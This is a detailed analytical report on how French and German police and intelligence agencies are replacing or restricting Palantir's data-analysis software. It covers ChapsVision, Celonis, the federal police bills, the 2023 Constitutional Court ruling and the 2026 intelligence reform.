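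Berthon's explanation that no suitable European product existed fits these dates. It is also convenient for an agency that has to justify repeated renewals. Henri Verdier, a former French digital ambassador, told a parliamentary inquiry in March 2026 that he had always thought the contract was a mistake. According to Verdier, quoted by the Observatoire des multinationales, Palantir makes itself indispensable by letting customers store a hundred times more data than before, which leaves them vulnerable in any dispute over prices.

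The two accounts are compatible. An agency that needs such a system every day cannot switch off the old one until the new one works, and the old supplier knows this when the contract comes up for renewal. Lacking an alternative therefore makes the agency about as dependent as a technical obstacle would. Replacing the system also takes technical work, and Sansoni himself calls the DGSI's systems complex.

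It is uncertain how much of the DGSI's work depends on Palantir. In his parliamentary question *Palantir est un ennemi national*, the left-wing opposition member Clouet asserts that the agency's staff refuse to install the software on computers used for counter-espionage and economic protection. He cites no source, and the title shows his hostility to the company. If he is right, the agency has less to migrate than the public debate suggests, but it has also done some of its most sensitive work without the platform for years. That would be a considerable drawback, because the agency bought the software to bring scattered information together.

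Splitting the tender into two lots could have made it easier to change suppliers later, because the state could have replaced either the company preparing the data or the one analysing them without starting again. But ChapsVision won both lots. Sansoni says his company wants to pass its skills to customers and move on to the next project, unlike Palantir, whose engineers often work inside a client's organisation for years. He has a commercial interest in saying so, and the claim will be hard to judge until a large government customer tries to manage without ChapsVision's help.

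Charles Thibout, a researcher at the Paris think tank IRIS, told the Financial Times that the switch was above all a political step, according to ERR's *Prantsuse tehnoloogiafirma püüab Palantirile konkurentsi pakkuda*. He asked whether the government really understood ChapsVision's technical abilities or wanted to quiet criticism of its own closeness to American technology companies. The timing of Lecornu's announcement gives his suspicion some support, but the tender had been running for five years by then, and ChapsVision had won the first lot before Trump returned to office.

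The company now has to deliver on a much larger scale. Its French contract, reportedly worth around €10 million, is open to the whole state administration, and Exame reports that it involves about 50 public agencies in addition to the ministries. As far as is known, the BfV has no Palantir system to replace, so it avoids the hardest part of the French project. But it would depend on the same developers for updates and repairs while they are moving the DGSI's systems, and they may well give priority to a French agency whose Palantir contract is expiring.

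## Palantir in the German police and the federal decision still open

As far as is known, the police in Hesse, North Rhine-Westphalia, Bavaria and Baden-Württemberg have contracts with Palantir, and the BfV does not. North Rhine-Westphalia decided in November 2026 to change supplier. The federal police authorities are still waiting for a law that would let them use such software.

### Four state contracts

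Hesse's police introduced HessenData, their version of Gotham, in 2017. The purchase led to a committee of inquiry in the state parliament, according to *„Big Data“ in der Polizei Nordrhein-Westfalen*, an article on a police IT blog. In 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court found the state's legal basis for the software unconstitutional, but Hesse still uses HessenData.

North Rhine-Westphalia awarded its contract in January 2020. The police use its system, DAR (a German abbreviation for "cross-database analysis and research"), against terrorism, organised crime, sexual violence against children, homicide and threats of mass shootings. DAR has about 1,700 users, according to Schmalenberg in *Umstrittene Polizeisoftware*.

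In 2020, the project's head at the state criminal police office said that DAR would process only data the police already held (Schönfeld, *Polizei NRW setzt bei Verbrechensbekämpfung und Gefahrenabwehr zukünftig neue Analysetechniken ein*). Later descriptions go considerably further. The state's interior minister, Herbert Reul, has called it a "digital puzzle" of the weapons register, residents' registration data and internal police systems. His ministry says officers also analyse outside sources such as social media (Monroy, 2026, *One of four German states ends Palantir contract*).

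The state first estimated the contract at about €14 million, but it will have paid Palantir €39 million by the time the company leaves. Extensions may account for some of the increase, but no public breakdown exists.

Bavaria's system, VeRA, has been running since about mid-2024. Specially trained officers can use it to search tens of millions of pieces of information, including data on witnesses, according to the Abendzeitung's *NRW setzt auf Münchner Polizei-Software*.

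In August 2025, dpa-AFX's *Was soll die Polizei dürfen?* reported that the Bavarian criminal police office had also negotiated a framework contract under which every other state and the federal government could buy Palantir's software for their police. By then, Baden-Württemberg's coalition of Greens and Christian Democrats had agreed to use the software after an internal dispute. The state's contract costs €25 million. In May 2026, taz listed Baden-Württemberg among the states whose police were already using Palantir's software, while the Süddeutsche Zeitung wrote only that the previous state government had decided to introduce it.

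| State | Start | Palantir contract ends | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesse | 2017 | 2027 | Still using Palantir |
| North Rhine-Westphalia | Trial phase from 2020 | October 2027 | Celonis will take over |
| Bavaria | About mid-2024 | April 2027 | Expects to extend by a year; could extend until 2031 |
| Baden-Württemberg | Coalition agreement in 2025 | 2030 | Wants a European alternative by then |

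In Baden-Württemberg, the Social Democrats want the state to stop using Palantir immediately, even though the contract has years to run. The state's data protection commissioner, Tobias Keber, also considers its use questionable.

### North Rhine-Westphalia's switch to Celonis

North Rhine-Westphalia's contract with Palantir was due to end in mid-October 2026. The state opened a Europe-wide tender for a successor that spring, and more than a dozen consortia submitted bids, according to the investor site article *Palantir Aktie*, which cites the investigative newsroom Correctiv. The tender was not finished when the contract ended, so the state signed a bridging contract with Palantir.

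On 24 November the interior ministry announced that Celonis had won the contract. Celonis is a Munich company known mainly for software that analyses business processes, such as how an order moves through a firm. Its police product, Lens, will run on the police's own secure systems. The contract can last up to seven years. The ministry says it costs less than the one with Palantir but has not published the price.

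The state invited Palantir to bid, but the company made no offer, according to the business newspaper Handelsblatt, cited in taz's *Abkehr von Palantir*. The ministry could therefore compare the Celonis bid only with what it had been paying Palantir. A new bid from Palantir might have been cheaper than its old contract.

Palantir told Handelsblatt that the lives and freedoms of German citizens could now depend on untested solutions, according to UA.News' *North Rhine-Westphalia police to replace Palantir system with Celonis software*. Palantir has an interest in saying so, but Celonis presented Lens only in late October, and this is its first German order for the product, according to krone.at's *Deutsche Polizei ersetzt Palantir durch Celonis*. The state has some protection against failure because Palantir's system will remain available for another eleven months while Celonis installs its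 own.

Palantir also said it had not bid for any new German security contract since 2022. If so, it did not bid for the BfV's contract, and the reports that the BfV rejected its offer are wrong. The later deal with Baden-Württemberg does not necessarily contradict the statement, because a state could buy through the Bavarian framework contract without a new tender. But a company that has just lost a large customer has a reason to say it wasn't competing, and the statement does not rule out informal talks with the BfV.

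North Rhine-Westphalia's new system may come from a German supplier and also analyse people's data more intensively than the old one. According to the tender documents, a change in the law had lifted a ban on using artificial intelligence in DAR and opened the way to data mining, the automated search for patterns not specified in advance. Auster's *Herbert Reul sucht neue Software im Kampf gegen Kriminelle* reports that the ministry said the procurement would show whether and how the police could use AI.

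### The practical case for Palantir

The Bavarian interior ministry says it wants to become more independent in the long run but needs VeRA until a German or European replacement is ready. This is probably the best argument for Palantir. Its software is finished and officers already know how to use it, while the police would have to buy, install and test a replacement during their normal work.

The police also say the software saves a great deal of time. Police in Bavaria say that compiling a suspect's records by hand from traffic stops, witness interviews and tapped phones can take several days. Reul says the software gathers in minutes what would otherwise take investigators weeks.

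Neither statement is backed by a published measurement, though searching ten databases at once is probably faster than searching them one by one. The time saved supports linking databases in general. It would favour Palantir only if rival products were slower or found less, and no German police force has published such a comparison.

Palantir points to successes in three states, which dpa-AFX summarised:

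- In Hesse in 2017, police arrested a teenager who was allegedly trying to build an explosive device for an attack.
- In North Rhine-Westphalia, the software helped investigators in the Bergisch Gladbach child abuse case. They connected one offender to a main suspect partly through an internet connection that both had used abroad.
- In Bavaria, after the 2024 attack on the Israeli consulate in Munich, police quickly established that the gunman they had shot dead had no previous record with them.

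The child abuse case is the strongest, because two people had a detail in common that an officer reading either file alone could easily have missed. The summary of the Hessian case leaves out what the software contributed to the arrest. The Munich result was useful in the hours after an attack, when police need to know whether they missed a warning, but searching each database for the name would have given the same answer more slowly. The supplier selected all three cases, and they don't include searches that found nothing or led officers to the wrong person, so they can't be used to work out how often the software helps.

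Critics mainly answer that a successful investigation does not justify how the software treats everyone else in the data. Tom Jennissen of the civil rights organisation Digital Society said the core problem was automated data processing, and that using other companies would not necessarily improve the situation. His objection would still apply if every reported success were genuine, because witnesses' data in VeRA is searchable whether or not a search catches anyone.

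Other critics accept that the police need such tools but deny that they need Palantir's. Konstantin von Notz, the Green party's deputy parliamentary leader, says that automated analysis can be very valuable to security authorities, but that the government neglected plenty of German and other European alternatives for years. The number of bidders in North Rhine-Westphalia supports his claim that alternatives exist. It will be clearer whether they work as well once Celonis takes over Palantir's work, probably in late 2027.

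### The Bundeswehr and the Federal Criminal Police Office

Germany's armed forces, the Bundeswehr, considered using Palantir but dropped the idea. According to taz, they did so because a Palantir employee would have been responsible for operating the program, which was unthinkable for the military. taz does not say who in the Bundeswehr gave this explanation.

If the account is right, the Bundeswehr objected mainly to having outsiders operate the system, and a French company that wanted to station its own engineers there would face the same objection. North Rhine-Westphalia kept the software but reduced a similar risk by running DAR in a high-security data centre and not allowing remote maintenance. That might still not be enough for a military user whose own staff could not operate the system alone.

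The Federal Criminal Police Office (Bundeskriminalamt, BKA) investigates terrorism and other serious crime and serves as the central office for all German police forces, so it relies on data from the states. It has long wanted common interfaces to that data. In May, taz reported that the states were likely to resist if federal authorities adopted Palantir, and that this could endanger the planned interfaces.

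This would be a good reason for the BKA to avoid Palantir even if its investigators thought it was the best product, because data-linking software is much less useful if the states withhold their data. taz does not report what the BKA's specialists think of Palantir's software.

### What the federal police bills would allow

On 29 April 2026, two weeks before the reports about the BfV, the federal cabinet approved new powers for automated data analysis, which went to the Bundestag as three bills. Two would give powers to the BKA and the Federal Police, which guards borders, railway stations and airports. The third would change the code of criminal procedure so that police could use analysis platforms to prosecute crimes.

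The government says no law currently permits that last use, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Geteiltes Echo zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse* (2026). The state laws cover preventing danger. The reported successes are therefore somewhat awkward as evidence, because child abuse investigations usually serve prosecution, although stopping ongoing abuse also prevents further harm.

The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit* (2026) sets out when the BKA, as the central office, could merge and analyse the data available to it. It could do so if specific facts suggested that someone had committed a serious crime from the list that also permits phone tapping. It could also do so if the facts suggested that a person would soon commit such a crime against the state's security, someone's life, health or freedom,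 or valuable property. The BKA could also target some people who are not suspects, unless their interests outweighed those of the police.

The BKA's president, a deputy or a BKA official qualified to be a judge could order the analysis without court approval. The bill prohibits discriminatory algorithms, and it prohibits decisions that seriously harm someone if they rest on the automated analysis alone. It also prohibits a direct connection to the internet or to registers outside police and criminal justice. However, officers could still add the results of targeted queries, including automated ones, to other state registers. If they could run such queries often and quickly, the ban on a direct connection would make little practical difference.

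The bill would also let the BKA use personal data to develop, test and train software, and pass such data to German companies for this purpose under a duty of secrecy. This would be allowed, for example, if removing people's identities from the data would take disproportionate effort. The supplier of an analysis platform might therefore see real police data, even though the BKA could not hand the analysis itself to anyone else.

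The bill does not tie the powers to any particular technology or product, so it neither selects nor excludes Palantir. The federal government expects to spend €40.7 million on building the technical environment in 2027 and 2028. Licences, operation and maintenance would cost another €20.7 million in 2027, rising to €27 million a year by 2030. If those costs rise steadily, the total by the end of 2030 will be about €136 million, roughly three and a half times what North Rhine-Westphalia is paying Palantir over a longer period. The estimate includes licence fees, which suggests that the government expects to buy at least part of the system from a company.

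The Bundestag first debated the bills on 8 July and sent them to its committees. The Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, complained that the wording on data analysis was too narrow and that it was unclear what "merged" data meant in practice. The meaning could matter a great deal to bystanders, because police might either combine records for one investigation and separate them afterwards, or keep a permanent pool in which everyone's records are already linked before any crime takes place.

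Several experts at a Bundestag hearing on 21 September considered the bills unconstitutional, according to Köver (2026) in *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig*. The Federal Bar had already expressed considerable doubts about whether an early draft properly accounted for how intrusive the analysis would be and how many people it would affect. No final vote on the bills had been reported by early December.

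The new Federal Police Act is separate from these bills. The Bundestag passed it two days after that first debate, and it took effect on 28 October. The act lets the Federal Police secretly monitor telecommunications and permits real-time facial recognition in video surveillance. The new powers listed in CILIP's *Neues Bundespolizeigesetz in Kraft getreten* (2026) do not include automated data analysis.

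### Dobrindt's position on Palantir

The federal interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, is responsible for the BKA and the Federal Police as well as the BfV. When the BfV's choice became known, he had not ruled out Palantir for federal authorities. But according to taz, he had recently said that he would prefer software developed in Germany or Europe. In April, dpa-AFX's *Kabinett gibt Ermittlern mehr digitale Befugnisse* reported that he did not give the impression that he wanted to use Palantir's software at federal level in the long term.

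These positions are compatible with buying Palantir as a stopgap, as the French DGSI did, until a European product is ready. Dobrindt may also have kept the option open to get better terms from other suppliers, or because he doubted they could deliver in time. He has not publicly explained his reasons.

His coalition partner, the Social Democrats, would make such a purchase difficult. Their interior affairs spokesperson in the Bundestag, Sebastian Fiedler, said in May that Palantir must not play any role at federal level. Von Notz said that Dobrindt was practically the only one still supporting the company. Both von Notz and Clara Bünger of the Left party feared that the new police powers would lead the government to buy Palantir's software, according to taz's *Mehr Ermittlungsbefugnisse für Polizei*.

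Schmalenberg reported that the federal government had yet to make its own purchase when North Rhine-Westphalia chose Celonis in late November. The federal police would have little use for an analysis platform before the bills pass, so the delay does not by itself mean that Dobrindt is holding out for Palantir.

### Whether different software hinders data exchange

By the end of 2027, German police forces may be using Palantir and Celonis side by side, with a third product at federal level and ArgonOS at the BfV. This could make it harder to share the results of an analysis, because each platform sorts people, places and events into its own scheme. If an officer in Munich used VeRA to merge four records into one person and link that person to a car and two addresses, the names and dates of birth would be fairly easy to transfer to another program. The links, the officer's notes and the reasons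 for treating the four records as one person might be lost, and a colleague in Düsseldorf would then have to repeat the checks.

A common product would reduce this work, which is an advantage of a framework contract open to every state. But two forces with the same program do not automatically share data. Each runs its own installation under its own law, and someone must still decide which data may leave it. Forces with different programs can exchange the original records through common interfaces if they agree on formats and on what each field means. Those records come from older police systems, which exist whichever platform analyses them.

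Politics may be a bigger obstacle for the BKA than file formats. If taz is right about the resistance in the states, choosing Palantir could leave the BKA with less data than choosing a product that no state uses, even though four states have Palantir contracts, which might favour the same software on technical grounds.

The Constitutional Court allows the BfV and the police to exchange data only under strict conditions, so some difficulty in doing so is intended by law. Using different software makes a permanent link between their databases slightly harder to build, but it gives the people in those databases little protection, because technicians could write a converter within weeks or months if a government told them to.

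## The Constitutional Court's 2023 ruling on police data analysis

Hesse's police bought Palantir software in 2017. In 2018 the state parliament passed a law for it, the first German state law on automated data analysis. Hamburg adopted nearly the same wording in 2019, although its police never used the power. On 16 February 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) found the most heavily used part of the Hessian law and its Hamburg counterpart unconstitutional. The judgment, *Automated data analysis* (2023), sets out how German lawmakers must limit such software, whoever makes it.

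### The two laws and the court's orders

Five people challenged the Hessian provision and six challenged Hamburg's. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF) organized both complaints. It filed the Hamburg complaint in November 2020 together with a journalists' union and three other groups, according to the GFF's *Trojans for the Office for the Protection of the Constitution*.

Each provision let the police analyse stored data either to avert a danger to certain legal interests or, as a precaution, to prevent the serious crimes for which German law also permits phone tapping. The precautionary power required only a "justified individual case", not a danger. The court reviewed only the precautionary power and declared the rest of the complaints inadmissible, so the power to avert dangers stayed in force.

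Hesse's interior ministry told the court that 2,099 people had access to the system and that the police used it in about 14,000 cases a year, 12,000 of them under the precautionary power.

The court declared Hamburg's precautionary power void, since nothing suggested that the police planned to use it soon. It let Hesse keep its own until 30 September 2023 at the latest, on much stricter terms. The police needed specific facts suggesting that someone had already committed a particularly serious crime, and they had to expect similar crimes that would endanger lives or state security. They had to justify each analysis in writing and exclude anything they had learned from phone taps, informants, bugged homes or similarly intrusive methods.

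The court accepted that the police have a legitimate interest in finding signs of serious crime that would otherwise stay hidden in their files, and that no milder method would work equally well. It did not ban data analysis platforms, but objected to how little the two laws required before the police could use them.

### Why linking lawful data is a new intrusion

The police had collected the data lawfully, but German law also restricts its reuse through a rule called purpose limitation. An authority may reuse data for the same task and to protect the same legal interests. Using it for a new purpose requires a separate legal basis. If the data came from intrusive surveillance, the new purpose must also be important enough that the constitution would allow an authority to collect the data again by equally intrusive means.

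The court found that this rule can be too weak for automated analysis. It dates from a time when people did most of the reading and linking, so their working hours limited how much they could learn. Analysis platforms are designed to remove that limit. By joining records, they can reveal a person's movements, habits and relationships, even if no single record contained them. The court therefore treats the analysis as a separate intrusion from the original collection, one that affects everyone whose data the software processes.

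In Hesse this included many people who were not suspected of anything. The platform automatically imported data from the police's case management system, which covers witnesses, people who report crimes and people involved in traffic accidents. When the judges asked how the police ensured such data were relevant, the ministry answered that nobody in the system was "uninvolved" in the police sense, because a person became involved as soon as the police recorded anything about them. By that definition, someone who reported a stolen bicycle was involved, and their data could be included in a terrorism search.

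### From the weight of intrusion to the intervention threshold

How serious the intrusion is depends mainly on the data and the method used to analyse them. More data make it more serious, particularly if they come from other authorities, the internet or secret surveillance. It is less serious if the law allows only data on suspects and their close contacts, excludes biometric data, or requires officers to add files by hand for each case. The court also considered the harm to a bystander smaller if the software compares their record within seconds, finds no match and nothing further happens.

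The least intrusive method is a search for a known name or number. The intrusion is more serious when the software follows links without a person prompting it, and more serious still when it looks for statistical patterns that nobody had a reason to search for. Software that rates the danger a particular person poses is among the most intrusive.

The intervention threshold, meaning the facts that must exist before the police may act, rises with this weight:

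- **A serious intrusion** needs both an identifiable danger and a particularly weighty interest to protect, such as life, liberty or the security of the state.
- **A less serious intrusion** needs only one of the two. If there is an identifiable danger, preventing a crime of considerable weight is enough.
- **An analysis that reveals no more than officers could realistically find by hand** may need only to respect purpose limitation, although the police can never run one without any grounds at all.

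An "identifiable danger" need not be imminent, but it must be based on specific facts, not just general experience with a type of crime. Those facts must show what kind of incident might happen and that it would happen within a foreseeable time. They must also point to particular people, known well enough for the police to aim the measure mainly at them.

Hesse and Hamburg had put almost no limits on data or methods, so the strictest threshold applied, and the laws' requirement of a "justified individual case" fell far short of it. Both states replied that their police did much less than the law allowed, and that the technology could not do everything the judges feared. The court did not accept this, because it measures a law by the intrusions it permits. Hamburg had even replaced the word "analysis" with "interpretation" to show that it did not want self-learning software, but the judges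 saw no significant difference between the two words.

A parliament can still allow analysis before there is an identifiable danger, but the statute must then set the main limits. It must specify which data may enter the platform and how much the software may do on its own, and it must expressly exclude self-learning systems. Authorities may settle technical details if they publish them. The court requires publication because people rarely find out that software has analysed their data, so they seldom sue, and judges get few chances to correct a vague rule.

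### Self-learning software, errors and private suppliers

The court uses "self-learning systems" to mean artificial intelligence. It is concerned that such a system may refine an officer's search profile, or create a new one, in ways that people can no longer follow. The police may use these systems only with special safeguards. The court also warns that software with fixed rules can be too complex for users and affected people to check.

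This leaves open how the ruling applies to products like ArgonOS, which use AI for translation and transcription as well as for finding links. Translating a message does not assess how dangerous its author is, and the court says that the weight of AI depends on its use. But the court's requirement to exclude self-learning systems from analysis below the strict threshold has no exception for translation. A legislature that wanted one would have to argue that translation only prepares the data and is not part of the analysis.

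Error-prone software makes an intrusion more serious. The court said that complex matching has high error rates and that the state may have to monitor how well a program performs over time, but it left the details open. It acknowledged that automation could prevent some discrimination but might also amplify it. If software searches large amounts of data for statistical patterns, the law must ensure that the data are good enough and that their selection does not distort the results. For example, if officers have stopped young men in one district far more often than elsewhere, the files will contain more links between those men, whether or not they commit more crimes.

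The court discussed suppliers only briefly, noting that third parties might manipulate or access data unnoticed if the police use software from private companies or foreign states. It treated this risk as a reason for safeguards rather than a ban, and it did not rank suppliers by country. ChapsVision is also a private company, so the concern still applies even though the company is French.

### The twelve-person example under the court's test

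Suppose the police, rather than an intelligence service, had received the hypothetical tip about an arson attack on an arms manufacturer. The court has not ruled on such a case, but its criteria give fairly clear answers for the two versions below.

In the narrow version, the law lets an officer look up who holds the phone number and then search the police's own reports on suspects for that name. The officer reads the 2023 report on "J. Keller". In the broad version, the software uses all four data stores, follows the links by itself and scores how dangerous each person is.

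| | Narrow search | Broad analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People in the network | 4 | 12 |
| Bystanders if every match is right | 0 | 7 |
| Bystanders if the report meant Jonas Keller | 3 | 10 |
| Finds the accomplice among Keller's calls | No | Yes |
| Probable weight of intrusion | Low | Very high |
| Grounds the police need | Purpose limitation may be enough | An identifiable danger and a particularly weighty interest |

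The narrow search leaves out the mother, the physiotherapist and the tenants' association, and the officer reading the report has a good chance of noticing that it describes a man. Even this search could be unlawful if an informant had supplied the report, because stricter rules apply to data from such sources.

The broad analysis would probably be unlawful based on the tip alone. The tip indicates a type of incident and leads to a person, but it comes from an unknown source and gives no time. An attack on an empty warehouse might also threaten only property, which counts as particularly weighty only if it is something like vital infrastructure. If officers then learned that Keller had bought fuel and watched the night shift arrive, those facts would probably meet the threshold, and officers could run the analysis that finds her accomplice. The delay is a real drawback of the court's approach,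 because the police may need the connection records to find the facts that would allow them to use the platform.

### Which thresholds apply to an intelligence service

If the BfV had to wait for an identifiable danger before every analysis, it could hardly use such software for its ordinary work of monitoring extremist groups, many of which are not planning a specific attack.

The court had dealt with this problem ten months before the police ruling, in *Bavarian Protection of the Constitution Act* (2022). Three members of organisations that Bavaria's state intelligence service was watching had challenged the service's powers, and the court found many of those powers unconstitutional. But it reaffirmed that a service without police powers may generally begin surveillance at a lower threshold than the police, as long as strict conditions govern the information it passes on.

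The service must have facts suggesting that a particular group or activity threatens the constitutional order or the state, but it does not have to show a danger. The measure must also be necessary to investigate that group. The court calls this a need for surveillance, which must be more urgent for heavier intrusions. A group's use of violence, its influence or its secrecy can make the need more urgent, while intrusive surveillance is harder to justify against a group that stays within the law. The service may not collect data merely in the hope that a suspicion will emerge. Many of the more intrusive methods also require prior approval from an independent body.

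Contact with a suspect is also not enough to justify aiming the more serious measures directly at someone outside the group. Keller's calls to her physiotherapist would therefore not justify watching the physiotherapist. An analysis platform complicates this rule because it can add the physiotherapist to the network without anyone choosing them as a target.

The court holds intelligence services to the police standard for two methods, bugging homes and secretly searching computers, because these reveal so much about a person that they cause harm even if no arrest can follow. The service may use them only if there is at least an identifiable danger and the police cannot act in time.

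The ruling concerned a state law, but the Bundestag's research service concluded that the court's reasoning could also apply to the federal law governing the BfV. The court had already found in September 2022 that the data-sharing powers in that federal law violated the constitution, according to the press release *Constitutional complaint challenging the sharing of personal data* (2022).

### Whether the police ruling carries over to the BfV

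In the GFF's *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts*, Görlitz (2026) writes that the 2023 standards are essentially transferable to intelligence services. She questions whether a service may run far-reaching analyses before a danger exists, especially with AI. At the very least, she argues, it should have to meet the highest of the graded thresholds for surveillance. That fallback leaves the BfV some room because it adapts the police standard to intelligence work and does not require a danger in every case. Germany's data protection authorities also see the ruling as relevant to both police and intelligence services, as shown by the title of their resolution, DSK's *Verfassungsrechtliche Anforderungen bei automatisierter Datenanalyse durch Polizei und Nachrichtendienste beachten!* (2023).

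The best argument for holding the BfV to looser limits than the police comes from the court's 2022 reasoning that the weight of an intrusion depends partly on what the authority can do with the result. In the 2023 police ruling, one of the main harms was that a wrong link could make an innocent person the target of further police measures, most of which the BfV cannot carry out. The court also noted in that ruling that a case-by-case check can be enough for an intelligence service, provided the measure does not intrude deeply into private life.

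This argument is good for limited searches but much weaker for profiling. In 2023 the court described creating a detailed picture of someone's movements and relationships as a harm in itself, and in 2022 it refused to lower the threshold for intelligence services when a method reveals that much. The BfV can also harm people without arresting them. For example, someone could lose a job at an airport if a security check turned up a false link to an extremist.

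Together, the two rulings probably allow the BfV to run simple searches on its usual grounds but require something close to the police standard for broad profiling. The court has not said where simple searches end and broad profiling begins. In *Algorithmische Aufklärung*, a paper for the think tank Interface, Goll (2024) similarly says that the police ruling does not apply directly to intelligence services but is a relevant guide for them.

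More immediately, Goll argues that the services had no specific law for complex analysis, although the BfV had been building up units for large data sets since 2014. The general clauses that let them process data can justify only minor intrusions. Görlitz likewise says that when the press reported the purchase, no law allowed the BfV to operate or even test a tool like ArgonOS. If the agency was already using the software in May 2026, as heise online wrote, then by Goll's reasoning it could lawfully have used only simple functions.

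The case for lower thresholds also depends on the BfV remaining unable to act against people. Görlitz argues that a service with powers to intervene can no longer claim the lower thresholds. Experts disagreed about this at an October 2026 Bundestag hearing on the government's reform of the intelligence services, which netzpolitik.org covered in *„Ich habe noch nie eine Vorschrift gesehen, die so offensichtlich verfassungswidrig ist“*. Markus Löffelmann, of the federal university for public administration, said that separating the services from the police protects fundamental rights and is therefore central to judging whether a measure is proportionate. His colleague Jan-Hendrik Dietrich thought the reform preserved the separation the court requires, since only the police could still make arrests. Dietrich is right that arrest is the clearest difference, but the court's 2022 argument refers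 to coercive follow-up powers in general, so a ban on arrests alone may not be enough to keep the lower thresholds.

### The complaints against Hesse and Bavaria

The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF) has since brought two more complaints against laws on police data analysis. In 2024 it challenged the rules Hesse had adopted to replace its unconstitutional ones, and in 2025 it challenged Bavaria's. The GFF still listed both complaints as pending in June 2026.

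The court could use the two complaints to settle some of what it left open in 2023. It did not decide whether the safeguards for AI were adequate, or whether a law that requires an identifiable danger must also limit the data and methods. The second question matters to Bavaria and any other state that prefers a strict threshold to a restricted platform. In September, Pfeffer (2026) wrote in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts* that the constitutional limits of automated analysis were in many respects still undecided. Because both complaints concern the police, even a detailed decision would leave room for argument about the BfV.

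## The 2026 intelligence law and the BfV's power to use such software

The BfV had reportedly bought and tested ArgonOS by mid-May 2026. The Bundestag did not pass a law on automated data analysis by the agency until 13 November, and in early December it was still unclear when the law would take effect. The BfV seems to have spent at least half a year with software it could not lawfully use in full.

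### The gap between the purchase and the law

The government has not publicly rebutted Görlitz's claim that even a test had no legal basis. In July it refused to answer the Left party's questions, including about the test, so nobody outside knows which law the agency relied on.

The obvious candidate for a legal basis is the *BVerfSchG*, the statute then in force. Its 2005 wording makes collecting and evaluating information the agency's task. The Bundesregierung's 2015 *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Verbesserung der Zusammenarbeit im Bereich des Verfassungsschutzes* listed expanding IT-based analysis among its aims. The government could argue that a platform only speeds up the evaluation the agency has always done.

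German law distinguishes between an authority's task, which is its purpose, and its powers to interfere with people's rights. Having a task does not give an authority those powers. The old law contained general powers to process data, but on Goll's reading they would cover little more than searching several files for a known name.

Whether the test was lawful depends mainly on whether the BfV used real data. If technicians loaded real files into the software, they interfered with the rights of everyone in those files, even if no analyst acted on the results. Using only invented people and phone numbers would have interfered with nobody's rights, and the GFF's objection would go too far. The public does not know which kind of data the BfV used. The agency may have had a good reason to use real files, because they would show how the program copes with misspelt names and badly scanned reports.

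Buying the licence is easier to defend, since a contract alone does not involve processing anyone's data. The BfV could also expect the coalition to pass a law, and such a system can take a long time to install, as it did in France.

Under the new law, the services may try out new intelligence methods only if the Bundestag's oversight panel agrees, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Geheimdienste dürfen künftig hacken, Daten mit KI auswerten und Wohnungen betreten*. The AfD and the Left currently have no members on that panel. The rule probably would not have covered the ArgonOS test, because the ministry's draft placed data analysis among the rules on processing stored data and did not list it as an intelligence method.

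### From the July draft to the November vote

The Constitutional Court had given the government until the end of 2026 to revise the rules on how the BND intercepts communications between Germany and other countries, according to beck-aktuell's *Nachrichtendienstreform beschlossen* (2026). That deadline did not cover data analysis by the BfV, but the government put the reforms of both services into one package. The Bundestag therefore had to consider a far-reaching new power for the BfV on the timetable set for the BND reform.

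The Interior Ministry opened its consultation on 3 July with a draft of about 700 pages. Görlitz replied on 14 July that nobody could review the whole text in the time allowed. The lawyers' association Deutscher Anwaltverein also criticised the short deadline. The cabinet adopted the bill on 12 August. It combined a new BfV law, a new BND law and the first separate statute for the Independent Control Council, according to Großwald's *Berlin's Cabinet Adopts the Intelligence Reform Giving BND and BfV Active Measures*.

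The Bundestag debated the bill, number 21/7868, for an hour on 24 September and sent it to committee. Dobrindt said the reform would turn the services into "real secret services", according to the Bundestag's *Gesetzentwurf zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts beraten* (2026). Data analysis was a fairly small part of the debate. Most speakers focused on powers that would let the services intervene themselves, for example by hacking an attacker's computers or secretly entering a home.

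In October, eight experts answered the interior committee's questions for four hours. The coalition then added 97 pages of amendments at short notice, as taz's *Bundestag beschließt „Jahrhundertreform“ der Geheimdienste* reports. One amendment gives confidential conversations with an AI the same protection from surveillance as conversations between people.

The Bundestag passed the law on 13 November by 309 votes to 190, with 71 abstentions, according to Head Topics' *Bundestag beschließt massive Reform der deutschen Nachrichtendienste*. The Christian Democrats and Social Democrats voted for it, and the AfD and the Left voted against it. The Greens abstained because they supported the new BND law but rejected the one for the BfV.

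A federal law also has to go to the Bundesrat, and the federal president has to sign it before publication. On 20 November the Bundesrat approved a law on cyber defence. Deutschlandfunk's *Sicherheitsbehörden erhalten mehr Befugnisse bei Cyberabwehr* (2026) does not mention the intelligence reform among that day's decisions, though a short news item can leave things out. No report of a Bundesrat decision on the reform, a signature or a date of entry into force had appeared by early December. Until the new law takes effect, the BfV has to work under the old one and cannot make full use of ArgonOS.

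### Which data the software may analyse

Section 37 of the July draft of the new BfV law contained this power, but the section's number and wording may have changed before the vote. Berliner Zeitung and beck-aktuell both report that the adopted law lets the BfV analyse data with AI, but Berliner Zeitung's summary omits the threshold for such analysis and the data it may cover.

The draft called the power "qualified evaluation". It allowed the BfV to run analysis software over all personal data in its own systems to learn something new. Görlitz points out that it made no exception for sensitive material such as biometric data, photographs and telephone data. It even covered recordings from bugged homes and files from secretly searched computers. The BfV can collect those only if there is at least an identifiable danger, but the draft did not require one for analysing them later.

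The draft also did not limit the analysis to data that the agency had collected lawfully, although the ministries' drafts for the federal police and prosecutors did. Other rules may require the BfV to delete unlawfully collected data, but the software could search the data until the agency deleted them.

The phrase "its own systems" could affect people with no connection to extremism. Most entries in NADIS come from security and reliability checks. If the phrase covers NADIS and no other rule keeps those entries separate, a baggage handler's record could enter the same analysis as an informant's report on a terrorist cell.

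The BfV's power to analyse everything it stores would also widen whenever the legislature gave it another way to collect data. The think tank interface reports that anyone can buy location data on millions of people in Germany, and that intelligence services around the world use such data, apparently including the German ones. Under the July draft, the BfV could analyse bought data once it had stored them. The federal data protection commissioner warned that the same draft let the agency request data from public bodies such as tax offices and universities automatically and almost without limit. Berliner Zeitung reports that under the adopted law, neither service may use the Federal Police's camera network or its real-time facial recognition.

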